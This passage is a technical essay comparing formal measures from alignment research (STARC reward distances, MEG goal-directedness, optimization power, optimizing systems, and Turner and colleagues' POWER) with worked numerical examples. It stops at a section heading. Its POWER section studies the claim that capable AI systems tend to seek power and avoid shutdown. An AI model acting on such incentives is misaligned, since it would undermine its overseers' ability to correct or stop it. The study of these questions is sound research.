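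Let π choose left or right with equal probability at the fork and always continue from the corridor to the room. The fork is worth (1 + 2.7)/2 = 1.85. The standard reward is 1 − 1.85 = −0.85 for going left and 2.7 − 1.85 = 0.85 for going right. With the shaped rewards, the corridor is worth −7 instead of 3, but the standard reward for going right is still 9 − 0.9 × 7 − 1.85 = 0.85. The distance between the two versions is therefore zero.

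As an example of rewards that really differ, suppose the true rewards behind three doors are 0, 1 and 2, and the learned rewards are 0, 2 and 2. Subtracting the averages gives (−1, 0, 1) and (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3). If we then divide each list by its Euclidean length, the distance between them is about 0.52. After the same steps, the reversed rewards 2, 1 and 0 are at a distance of 2 from the true ones, the largest possible.

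Skalse and colleagues relate this distance to the harm that a wrong reward can do. Suppose someone switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward. Let W be the most true reward they could lose, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. For the three doors, the last two have the same learned reward, so a person might switch from the third to the second and lose 1 out of a possible 2, which makes W 0.5. For the reversed rewards, W is 1.

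A distance d is sound if W ≤ U·d for some constant U, so a small distance guarantees a small loss. It is complete if W ≥ L·d for some positive constant L, so a large distance means a large loss is possible. The same constants must hold for every pair of reward functions in the environment. Every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

Any two distances d and d′ that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. They satisfy L·d ≤ W ≤ U′·d′, so d is at most U′/L times d′. Swapping d and d′ gives a bound in the other direction. A separate condition in the definition of completeness covers reward functions under which all policies do equally well.

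This works because a reward function acts as a direction in the space of policies. We can describe a policy by how often it makes each possible step, with later steps discounted. Its value is then the sum, over all steps, of each step's frequency times its reward. Two reward functions conflict to the extent that their directions differ, and every STARC distance measures the angle between those directions up to constant factors. Most of a reward function's entries have no effect on its direction. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries, but only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions remain after the first step of standardization.

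This is the strongest uniqueness result about goals. A proof that a learning algorithm's error shrinks to zero under one STARC distance holds for all of them, and any other distance that gives both guarantees must be equivalent to them. Because this equivalence is only up to constant factors, two STARC distances may rank two learned rewards differently by closeness to the true one. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar limitation in individual cases.

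The choice of distance also makes a practical difference. Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance using Euclidean lengths and 0.873 for one using sums of absolute values. It was 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that isn't sound or complete.

Estimation is harder in large environments. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimate for the negated reward was 1.71. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to sampling noise, which always adds to the total because the calculation sums absolute values. The estimates still ranked the five reward functions in the expected order.

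### What STARC assumes about the environment

A STARC distance depends on the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the starting distribution and the discount rate, and the theorem applies separately to each choice of these. Suppose two reward functions at the fork both give 1 for the left-hand room, but the first gives 3 for the right-hand room and the second gives 1.2. If γ = 0.9, going right is worth 2.7 under the first and 1.08 under the second, so going right is better under both and the distance between them is zero. If γ = 0.5, going right is worth 1.5 under the first and 0.6 under the second, so going left is now better under the second, and the Euclidean version of the distance is 2, its maximum.

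Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on transition probabilities a meaningful limitation, because researchers can estimate the distance by sampling from the environment. This is reasonable when researchers can test the system where people will use it, but less reassuring when the system will face situations nobody has modelled. EPIC doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, but it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. Some versions of STARC also ignore the transition probabilities, with weaker guarantees.

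The theorem also depends on what counts as harm. W covers every pair of policies, including bad ones that no competent agent would consider, and Skalse and colleagues call this standard fairly strong. A weaker standard might allow less strict distances. The proofs require finitely many states and actions, although researchers can still compute the distances in continuous environments.

### How strongly a goal predicts behaviour

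STARC compares two goals but doesn't measure whether a system pursues either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

In their main example, a piece of cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse sees it and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility function U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. To compute the mouse's MEG for this utility function:

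1. For each level of expected utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are the predictions of the hypothesis that the mouse pursues U with some degree of competence. For a single decision, they are the Boltzmann policies with different values of β.
2. Choose the one that best predicts the mouse. Here it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability for the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
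3. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, which is ln ½ ≈ −0.69.

The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

For several decisions, the general formula adds up the same difference at each one:

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( ln q(D) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is the action it takes at a decision, n is the number of options there, and q(D) is the probability the predictor gives to that action in the situation. The maximum is over all predictors from step 1.

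MacDermott and colleagues prove that shifting the utility function or multiplying it by any nonzero number leaves MEG unchanged. An earlier method lacked this property. With β fixed at 1, it gives the always-successful mouse a score of −0.13 for U and −0.018 for 2U, so doubling the utilities would make the mouse seem more goal-directed. Choosing the best β for each utility function removes the problem, because doubling the utilities halves the best β.

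Since the number can be negative, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. Both mice provide equally strong evidence that cheese affects their choices. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple way to tell the two apart, which is to make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

### Adding a useless action

Besides rescaling the utility function, we can change the description by changing the list of actions. Suppose we give the mouse a third option that never leads to the cheese, such as staying still, and the mouse never uses it. Its behaviour hasn't changed, but a uniform guess now gives each option a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

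The best predictor assigns probability 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.1 to each of the other two options. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.64. The uniform guess scores ln ⅓ ≈ −1.10, so MEG rises from 0.19 to 0.46.

One could defend this result, since MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a mouse that ignores a third way to fail does provide more evidence. But the same thing happens when the options haven't changed. Suppose the mouse can begin a move with either paw, uses each half of the time, and the choice makes no difference. We can then list its moves in several ways.

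| How we list the mouse's options | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| Towards, away | 0.19 |
| Towards, away with the left paw, away with the right paw | 0.46 |
| Towards with the left paw, towards with the right paw, away | 0.04 |
| Both directions with either paw | 0.19 |

The score changes by a factor of ten between the second and third rows, although the mouse does the same things. Splitting "away" makes success by chance look less likely, and splitting "towards" makes it look more likely. This is the action version of state splitting. MEG is invariant only if we split every option into equally many parts that the mouse uses equally often.

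Dividing MEG by its largest possible value doesn't solve the problem. With two options, the mouse scores 28% of the maximum. Adding one useless option raises this to 42%, and adding eight raises it to 59%.

The choice of which actions to list can also change which of two systems scores higher. A second mouse that has two options and moves towards the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37. This is higher than the first mouse's score if we list two options for the first mouse, but lower if we add a third that it never uses. So we have to decide what counts as a separate action and which unused actions to include before we can use MEG to rank two systems.

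### Choosing what the goal could be about

Researchers often don't know which utility function to test. They can then compute MEG as the highest score over all utility functions of some chosen variables, such as the mouse's final position. These variables are another free choice, and MacDermott and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on them.

If the variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what the system does. This is the second explanation of the smoker in a different form. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. If researchers leave out the variable that the system is trying to influence, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a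 goal rather than proof that the system has none.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal while wind pushed it towards a cliff. For an optimal agent, MEG with respect to the task's own reward was 37.8 when the goal covered one square along each of two edges, and 18.9 when it covered four. It fell because more policies succeed at the easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. But the highest MEG over the utility functions a small neural network could find stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

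In another test, an agent that acted at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the task's own reward, but 26.1 for the best utility function found. This is probably because MEG's predictors assign a low probability to serious mistakes, while this agent was as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a harmless one. MEG therefore depends on a particular model of how goal-directed systems make mistakes.

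Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores. If they differ only in their first action, they may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment, and MEG takes into account only the situations a system reaches.

### Agents and devices

MEG measures how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random choice does, but many systems without goals don't behave randomly. A thermostat that always turns on the heating when a room is cold gets the highest possible MEG for the goal of keeping the room warm, even though a simple mechanical rule predicts its behaviour equally well.

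*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The device explanation is a weighted average of many specific rules, and the agent explanation is a weighted average of many specific goals. The two explanations start with equal probability, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. The method assumes that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs.

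Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals, and the possible device rules used only the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. Their method classified a triangle that moved in circles or followed the walls as a device. It classified one that took the shortest path to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was also classified as an agent, because no simple reactive rule explained its path well.

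The result depends heavily on the prior, as shown by a triangle that headed for one balloon and then changed course towards another. For the same movements, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent if the agent explanation allowed occasional changes of goal, and about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device if it did not. The prior probability that a system is an agent also matters. For the triangle that took the shortest path, lowering that prior from one half to one in a thousand would leave the final probability of an agent just below one half.

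The method gave a triangle that moved at random a 92% probability of being a device. Neither explanation fitted the triangle's movement well, but the method has no third category.

Orseau and colleagues also consider priors that cover every possible program. Under a prior based only on program length, a device can include a general planning program. Any agent can then be described as a device, with a description longer by at most a constant, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour an agent. Penalizing computation time weakens this limit, but if the penalty applies to devices' calculations and not to agents' planning, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal's description, but do not derive the factor of two from any principle.

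*Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency* treats the answer as relative to an observer. Dennett's discussion of the thermostat supports this view. "Start heating if it is cold" and "keep the room warm" are about equally simple, so it would be odd to insist on a definite answer. But relativity is less acceptable when a single assumption about changing goals swings the odds from hundreds of trillions to one in one direction to a trillion to one in the other.

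### Is any measure of goal-directedness unique?

MacDermott and colleagues prove that one ingredient of MEG is unique. In an MDP, each achievable level of expected utility has exactly one most random policy, so the utility function and the environment determine the predictors. But MEG itself is not the only measure with its main properties.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" lists three desirable properties of MEG. Shifting or rescaling the utility function doesn't change it. It is zero for random behaviour and reaches its maximum when the system always takes uniquely best actions. It is also zero if the system can't affect the variables in the utility function. MEG squared, divided by MEG's maximum, has all three properties too, but can rank systems differently. The first mouse, with three listed options, scores 0.46 on MEG, and the second mouse scores 0.37. On the new measure they score 0.192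 and 0.195, which reverses their order.

*Agents and Devices* contains no uniqueness theorem either. Bayes' rule fixes how the probabilities change with evidence, but the two sets of explanations and their priors are free choices.

Skalse and colleagues could prove that STARC is essentially unique because they tied it to a separately defined quantity, the worst loss from relying on the wrong reward. Neither of these two approaches to measuring goal-directedness has an agreed quantity of that kind. Both measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than some alternative does, but one uses uniform guessing as the alternative and the other uses a collection of mechanical rules. A uniqueness theorem would need either conditions that determine which alternative to use or a separate quantity that the measure has to track, such as how well the system would do in new environments.

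## Optimization power: a fixed formula with an open reference distribution

MEG judges a system by its actions. Optimization power looks only at the outcome, and measures how unlikely anything as good would have been if nobody had been trying. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, defines it with two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best. The other is a reference distribution, which gives each outcome a probability or a weight. The optimization power of an outcome x is

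OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the reference distribution. Suppose a system achieves the second best of eight equally weighted outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the probability is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result is worth about 20 bits.

For example, suppose a messy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy by itself. A robot that tidies it has exerted 11 bits of optimization power. The score is still 11 bits even if the owner is certain that the robot will succeed, because it depends only on what would happen without the robot.

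The preference ordering needs some support independent of the outcome. Yudkowsky imagines 30 coin flips that give a random-looking string. If we suppose that some mind wanted exactly that string, we would measure 30 bits of optimization, and we could do the same for any other string. He answers that we must also count the bits needed to describe the goal. Specifying an arbitrary string of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, so supposing such a mind doesn't make the flips any easier to describe.

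### Only the order of the outcomes matters

If f is a strictly increasing function, then f(u(y)) ≥ f(u(x)) exactly when u(y) ≥ u(x). Replacing a utility function u with f(u) leaves the same outcomes "at least as good as x", so the optimization power stays the same. This invariance covers far more transformations than the positive affine ones that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows.

The drawback is that the measure does not depend on how much better one outcome is than another. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely beforehand, setting it correctly counts as 1 bit of optimization, less than rolling a 5 on a die.

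The loss matters more for actions with uncertain results. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, score an action by the average optimization power of its outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and the reference distribution gives each a probability of 1/3. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits. An action that produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2 but scores ½ × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79 bits.

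Any formula that keeps this invariance will disagree with expected utility in some cases. Lowering the middle utility from 3 to 1 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged but gives the gamble the higher expected utility. A measure that depends only on the order must rank the two actions the same way before and after the change, so it disagrees with expected utility in at least one of the two cases.

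### Why the formula has a logarithm

Many functions of the reference probability p get larger as p gets smaller, including 1 − p and 1/p. One extra condition is enough to select the logarithm. Suppose g(p) is the score for achieving something with reference probability p, and that:

1. g decreases as p increases.
2. g(pq) = g(p) + g(q), so the scores add when independent probabilities multiply.

Write p as 2⁻ᵗ and let h(t) = g(2⁻ᵗ). Halving the probability t times then has a score of h(t), and the second condition becomes h(s + t) = h(s) + h(t). Adding h(1) to itself gives h(n) = n·h(1) for every whole number n. Dividing a step into equal parts gives h(m/n) = (m/n)·h(1) for every fraction. Because h increases with t, the fractions on either side of an irrational number leave only one possible value for it. So h(t) = t·h(1) for every t, which means that

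g(p) = −K log₂ p, where K = h(1) is a positive constant.

If a probability of one half is worth 1 bit, then K = 1 and we have Yudkowsky's formula.

This is the standard argument for the information content of an event, related to Shannon's proof for entropy but simpler. Yudkowsky doesn't give this argument. He takes the logarithm because the probabilities are usually astronomically small, such as the chance of getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters in a book. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel introduce the logarithm as a convenient way to get a number of bits. Nobody seems to have published a uniqueness theorem for optimization power itself.

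The argument also starts from the probability of doing at least this well, without justifying that choice. Yudkowsky says that the number "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that a high score is strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on the post objected that evidence depends on the probability of the actual outcome with and without an optimizer, not on the probability of an outcome at least as good. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there is none, even though the chance of doing that well by luck is only 1 in 1,024.

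### Why the scores for two tasks don't add up

Succeeding at two independent tasks is not always worth the sum of their scores, so the second condition should not be read as a claim about tasks. With a fair die and a preference for high numbers, a 5 has a 1/3 chance of being equalled or beaten, so it is worth 1.58 bits. If the scores added, a 5 on each of two dice would be worth 3.17 bits.

Suppose the utility of a pair is the sum of the two dice. Six of the 36 pairs have a sum of 10 or more and so are at least as good as (5, 5): (5, 5), (4, 6), (6, 4), (5, 6), (6, 5) and (6, 6). The probability of rolling one of them is 1/6, so the optimization power of (5, 5) is only 2.58 bits. A result of 3.17 bits requires a probability of 1/9, which is the chance that both dice show at least 5. That condition excludes (4, 6) and (6, 4), even though they have the same utility as (5, 5).

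The gap widens as the number of dice grows. If a hundred dice all show 5, adding the separate scores gives about 158 bits, but the chance that a hundred fair dice total at least 500 corresponds to only about 65 bits.

Choosing a different utility function for the pair doesn't help, because no complete ranking of the pairs makes the scores always add up. If one did, (6, 6) would be worth log₂ 36 bits, so no other pair could be as good. The pairs (5, 6) and (6, 5) would each be worth log₂ 18 bits, so the only pairs at least as good as (5, 6) would be (5, 6) itself and (6, 6), and likewise for (6, 5). Each would then be strictly better than the other, which is a contradiction.

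This limits what the logarithm argument establishes. Additivity is reasonable to want in a measure of optimization, but the formula is additive only for probabilities. In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up to their first post, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest looking for conditions on a sequence of optimization events, modeled on Shannon's additivity. They say they haven't worked out how to formulate these conditions.

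### Choosing the reference distribution

Yudkowsky describes the reference in two ways. At first he counts the outcomes, or uses some measure of the size of the space. Later he describes "unoptimized probabilities", which say how likely each outcome would be with no optimizer at work. These can give very different answers. For a die that shows 6:

| Reference | Probability of a 6 | Optimization power |
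|---|---|---|
| Six faces with equal weight | 1/6 | 2.58 bits |
| Equal weights, with the 6 listed as three outcomes | 3/8 | 1.42 bits |
| Equal weights, with the 1 listed as three outcomes | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| The 6 listed as three outcomes that share its probability | 1/6 | 2.58 bits |
| A die loaded to show 6 half of the time | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The three versions of the 6 might differ only in which way the die is facing when it stops. Under a uniform count, recording this irrelevant detail cuts the score by nearly half. If the reference is a real probability distribution, the three versions share the original 1/6, and the score stays the same. Unlike Shannon's entropy, optimization power is therefore invariant under state splitting whenever each state's reference probability is divided among its versions.

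A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example of the problem with counting. Someone could list countless undesirable ways for the laws of physics to break down. Any ordinary outcome would then rank above nearly everything on the list, so a person who did nothing would seem a tremendous optimizer.

For single outcomes and a fixed preference ordering, the choice of reference matters little, because a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one. But it affects comparisons between systems with different goals. The second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits. Rolling a 6 scores higher than that, at 2.58 bits, if we list six faces, but lower, at 1.42 bits, if we split the 6 into three outcomes. The reference can also change which of two actions scores higher. In the example with three outcomes, the gamble scored higher than the safe action under equal probabilities.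 If the reference instead gives the worst outcome a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, the safe action scores 2.32 bits and the gamble 1.66.

Using the "unoptimized" probabilities removes the arbitrary counting, but someone still has to decide what would happen without optimization. If the robot's owner would otherwise have tossed a coin to decide whether to hire a cleaner, the tidy room counts as about 1 bit of optimization instead of 11. Yudkowsky mentions solutions that seem obvious to a person but a chimpanzee would struggle to find. These measure many bits if the reference distribution is random behaviour, but almost none if it is ordinary human thinking.

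MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's default distribution describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. One reader noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem. In the same discussion, a defender of the proposal suggested a controlled experiment that would involve setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without it, and comparing the results. Researchers can then measure the reference distribution, once they have agreed on what to remove and what to leave in its place. That agreement is easy to reach for a robot in a room but much harder for a tree, a company or a part of a neural network, where it isn't clear what removing the optimizer would mean.

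A similar choice affects Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over many environments. The weights of the environments depend on the choice of a universal machine, like the one in Kolmogorov complexity. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if this choice is constrained.

### Measures that use the size of utilities

Achieving the second best of three outcomes seems more impressive if that outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore looked for a measure that depends on differences in utility but not on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale.

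Their first attempt measures utility relative to the worst outcome. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For a die with utilities 1 to 6, a 6 contributes 5 of the 15 units above the minimum, so rolling a 6 scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

But an outcome that never happens can change the score. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, the score for the 6 becomes 2.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel recognized this sensitivity, but they wrongly say that a bad enough outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the differences between the possible ones matter less, and the score approaches Yudkowsky's.

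In *Optimisation Measures* they tried Shannon's method and began with conditions. Let p be the default distribution over a finite set of outcomes and q the distribution that an action produces. They wanted a score that:

1. varies continuously with p, q and the utility function u;
2. stays the same if we shift u or multiply it by a positive number;
3. is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged;
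4. is higher for actions with higher expected utility;
5. gives a random mixture of two actions the weighted average of their scores.

They proved that these conditions allow only rescaled versions of expected utility. In other words, the score must be

OP = (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / c,

where c is a unit that may depend on p and u, and that doubles when all the utilities double. The theorem needs a small correction, which is to exclude utility functions that rate every outcome the same. Multiplying any utility function by smaller and smaller numbers brings it arbitrarily close to one of these without changing the score, so continuity would otherwise force every score to be zero.

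This is the closest result to a uniqueness theorem in the literature on optimization power, but it doesn't fix the unit, c. We could set c to the difference between the best and worst utilities, or to the standard deviation of the utilities when all outcomes have equal weight. Suppose one system raises the expected score of a die by 1, and another raises the chance of heads from 50% to 75%, where heads has utility 1 and tails 0. The coin system scores higher with the first unit (0.25 against 0.20), but the die system scores higher with the second (0.59 against 0.50), so the conditions don't determine which system optimizes its own goal more.

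MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel treat the theorem as a negative result because they had hoped for something more informative than expected utility. They drop the fifth condition and adopt a proposal by alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, which scores an action by the smallest change to the default distribution that would do at least as well. An agent therefore gets no credit for disturbing the world more than its goal requires.

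They measure the change from p to p′ with the KL divergence D(p‖p′) and mention that other choices are possible. The choice has large effects. With D(p‖p′), a robot that always tidies the room has infinite optimization power. With D(p′‖p), it has 11 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's formula. A robot that succeeds half of the time has about 1 bit with D(p‖p′) and 4.5 bits with D(p′‖p).

### Replacing the reference with a target

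Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, also connects optimization with bits, but without a default distribution. His probabilities describe what the optimizer wants the world to look like. Given a utility function u, he defines a model that assigns each outcome the probability

P₂(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z,

where α is a positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An efficient code based on this model describes the outcome x in −log₂ P₂(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x) bits. Better outcomes have shorter descriptions, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected length of the description. If the goal is a house, for example, the code describes a finished house in few bits and a pile of lumber in many.

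α can be chosen freely. Raising a die from 3 to 5 saves 2 bits if α = 1 and 20 bits if α = 10, although both models represent the same preferences. Wentworth notes that each utility function has a whole family of models. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the equivalence is exact but isn't a useful measure of optimization in bits, because the bits saved are just relabeled units of utility. This seems right, though Wentworth's main aim was to reinterpret utility maximization, and the equivalence does that for any α.

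The choice of variables matters as well. A commenter imagined a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks, where one person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. If the description covers only the rocks' positions, each goal selects one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, or 44 bits under a uniform count, but filling the top row takes far more work. Wentworth replied that energy is a limited resource with other uses, so a full description of the problem has to include it. Including it makes bits correspond better to effort, but someone must first decide how much of the rest of the world to describe.

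### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, even if disturbed on the way. The system includes both the optimizer and the thing it acts on, so the definition doesn't require separating them or asking what would happen without the optimizer.

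One example of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still converges to the same answer. A tree is another example, since it grows back after losing a branch. Bouncing billiard balls aren't an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle isn't one either, because the target set, in which all the water is inside, is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

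The remaining free choice is how to measure the size of a set. Flint argues that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. It tends towards maximum entropy, but nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to that state, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. This conclusion depends on counting microscopic configurations. If we described the universe only by its entropy and gave every entropy level equal weight, maximum entropy would be a small target, and the universe would look like a strong optimizing system.

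Counting points doesn't work in infinite spaces. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* notes that a small interval around a square root contains as many points as the set of all positive numbers. Measuring length instead fixes this but brings back the dependence on coordinates. For example, if the basin runs from 1 to 100 and the target from 1 to 10, the target occupies one eleventh of the basin on a linear scale and half of it on a logarithmic scale.

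Flint also grades systems by the number and size of the disturbances they can survive, which requires a list of possible disturbances. A reviewer of the post called the disturbance condition redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin reaches the target by definition. The reviewer's larger complaint was that the definition also covers pandemics and runaway global warming, since it doesn't require a system to learn or cope with unfamiliar environments.

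### Later attempts to work from the ordering alone

Alex Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) compares a system's progress up a preference ordering with the average progress from a set of starting conditions. This works for systems that move up the ordering by themselves, but the set of starting conditions then serves as the reference distribution. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) says that numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from worst to best is like assuming a uniform distribution without justification. It also finds that scoring a whole history from an ordering requires choosing its worst moment, its median moment or some other quantile.

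*Order-theoretic optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, bases its definition on the ordering itself, in the hope of proving broadly applicable theorems. This avoids arbitrary weights as long as the theorems concern only whether a system moves up the ordering. An ordering can't determine how many bits a move counts for, so comparing the strength of two optimizers would still need a reference distribution or some other scale.

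## POWER: which choices change who counts as powerful

Optimization power measures what a system has achieved, whereas power in the everyday sense is what someone could achieve if they tried. Money gives people this kind of power, and being locked in a cell takes it away. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so some researchers expect highly capable AI systems to seek power. Critics reply that this argument attributes human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the question precise. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, introduces a measure of it called POWER, and proves theorems about when optimal behaviour leads to it.

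### From optimal value to POWER

Turner and colleagues use an MDP in which each state has a reward. They build the POWER of a state s in four steps:

1. Take one reward function R, which represents one goal, and compute the optimal value of s.
2. Average the optimal value over a probability distribution of reward functions.
3. Subtract the reward of s itself.
4. Multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, where γ is the discount rate.

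In symbols,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the optimal value of s under R, and E is the average over reward functions.

The first two steps express the definition of power. Optimal value measures how well the agent can achieve one goal, and averaging extends this to a range of goals.

There is also a good argument for the third step. An agent can't control where it already is, so the reward of its current state shouldn't count towards its power. Suppose γ is 0.5, and a lobby with an average reward of 1 leads only to a permanent cell with an average reward of 0.2. A cellar with an average reward of 0 leads only to a permanent hall with an average reward of 0.8. The average optimal value is 1.2 in the lobby and 0.8 in the cellar, but the POWER is 0.2 in the lobby and 0.8 in the cellar. If every state has the same average reward, the subtraction doesn't change how the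 states rank.

The fourth step, multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, is mostly a convention. The discounted weights on all future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The multiplication makes them add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards. The factor is the same for every state, so it can't affect which of two states has more POWER at a given discount rate.

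Taking the mean in the second step is harder to justify. Suppose two goals are equally likely. One state lets the agent get a reward of 1 under the first goal and 0 under the second, and another state does the reverse. The two states have equal POWER. If we multiply all the rewards of the second goal by ten, the order of policies under that goal stays the same, but the second state now has ten times the POWER of the first. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no basis for comparing the utilities of different people, and averaging over reward functions requires the same kind of comparison between goals.

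Optimal value also assumes perfect competence. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that an ordinary person has the power to win the lottery. Suppose one state leads to either of two permanent outcomes, and another leads to any of three, but two of those three each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. If the outcomes' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the first state has a POWER of 2/3 and the second 3/4. For an agent that will never find the two special actions, the second state has a value of only 1/2. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows, so the agent's competence becomes another input.

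### Shutdown and two rooms

In the paper's main example, an agent chooses between three places that it can never leave:

- Shutdown is a single state.
- The open room has two states. The agent can stay in either one or move between them.
- The restricted room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them. If it moves to the other, it has to come back on the next step.

Rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, and that reward is 1/2 on average, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2.

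In the open room, the agent goes to the state with the higher reward and stays there. The larger of two independent uniform numbers is 2/3 on average, so the open room has a POWER of 2/3.

In the restricted room, let x be the reward of the state where the agent can stay and y the reward of the other. If x is larger, the agent stays. If y is larger, it alternates and gets y on every second step. In both cases its weighted average reward is

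(max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ).

The average of max(x, y) is 2/3 and the average of x is 1/2, so a restricted room that the agent enters at the first state has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and 0.59 when γ is 0.9. It lies between the POWER of shutdown and that of the open room for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

This order is intuitive, but it depends on the reward distribution and the list of states we chose. In other environments, the discount rate also matters.

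### Choosing the reward distribution

If the only possible reward function gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and both rooms have a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues use this example to show that POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions.

If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, this extreme case can't occur, but some reversals still can. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a hatch leads to shutdown or to an open room with four states. For a very patient agent (γ close to 1) and uniform rewards, the hatch has a POWER of about (1/2 + 4/5)/2 = 0.65, slightly less than the 2/3 of the two-state room. Suppose instead that each state has a 10% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise a reward of 0. The two-state room has at least one reward of 1 with probability 0.19, so its POWER is 0.19. The hatch's POWER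 is about (0.10 + 0.34)/2 = 0.22, which is more than the two-state room's.

The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution between 0 and 1, which is one reason to choose it. But the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its coordinates, so this reason works only after someone has chosen the scale for rewards.

### Choosing the discount rate

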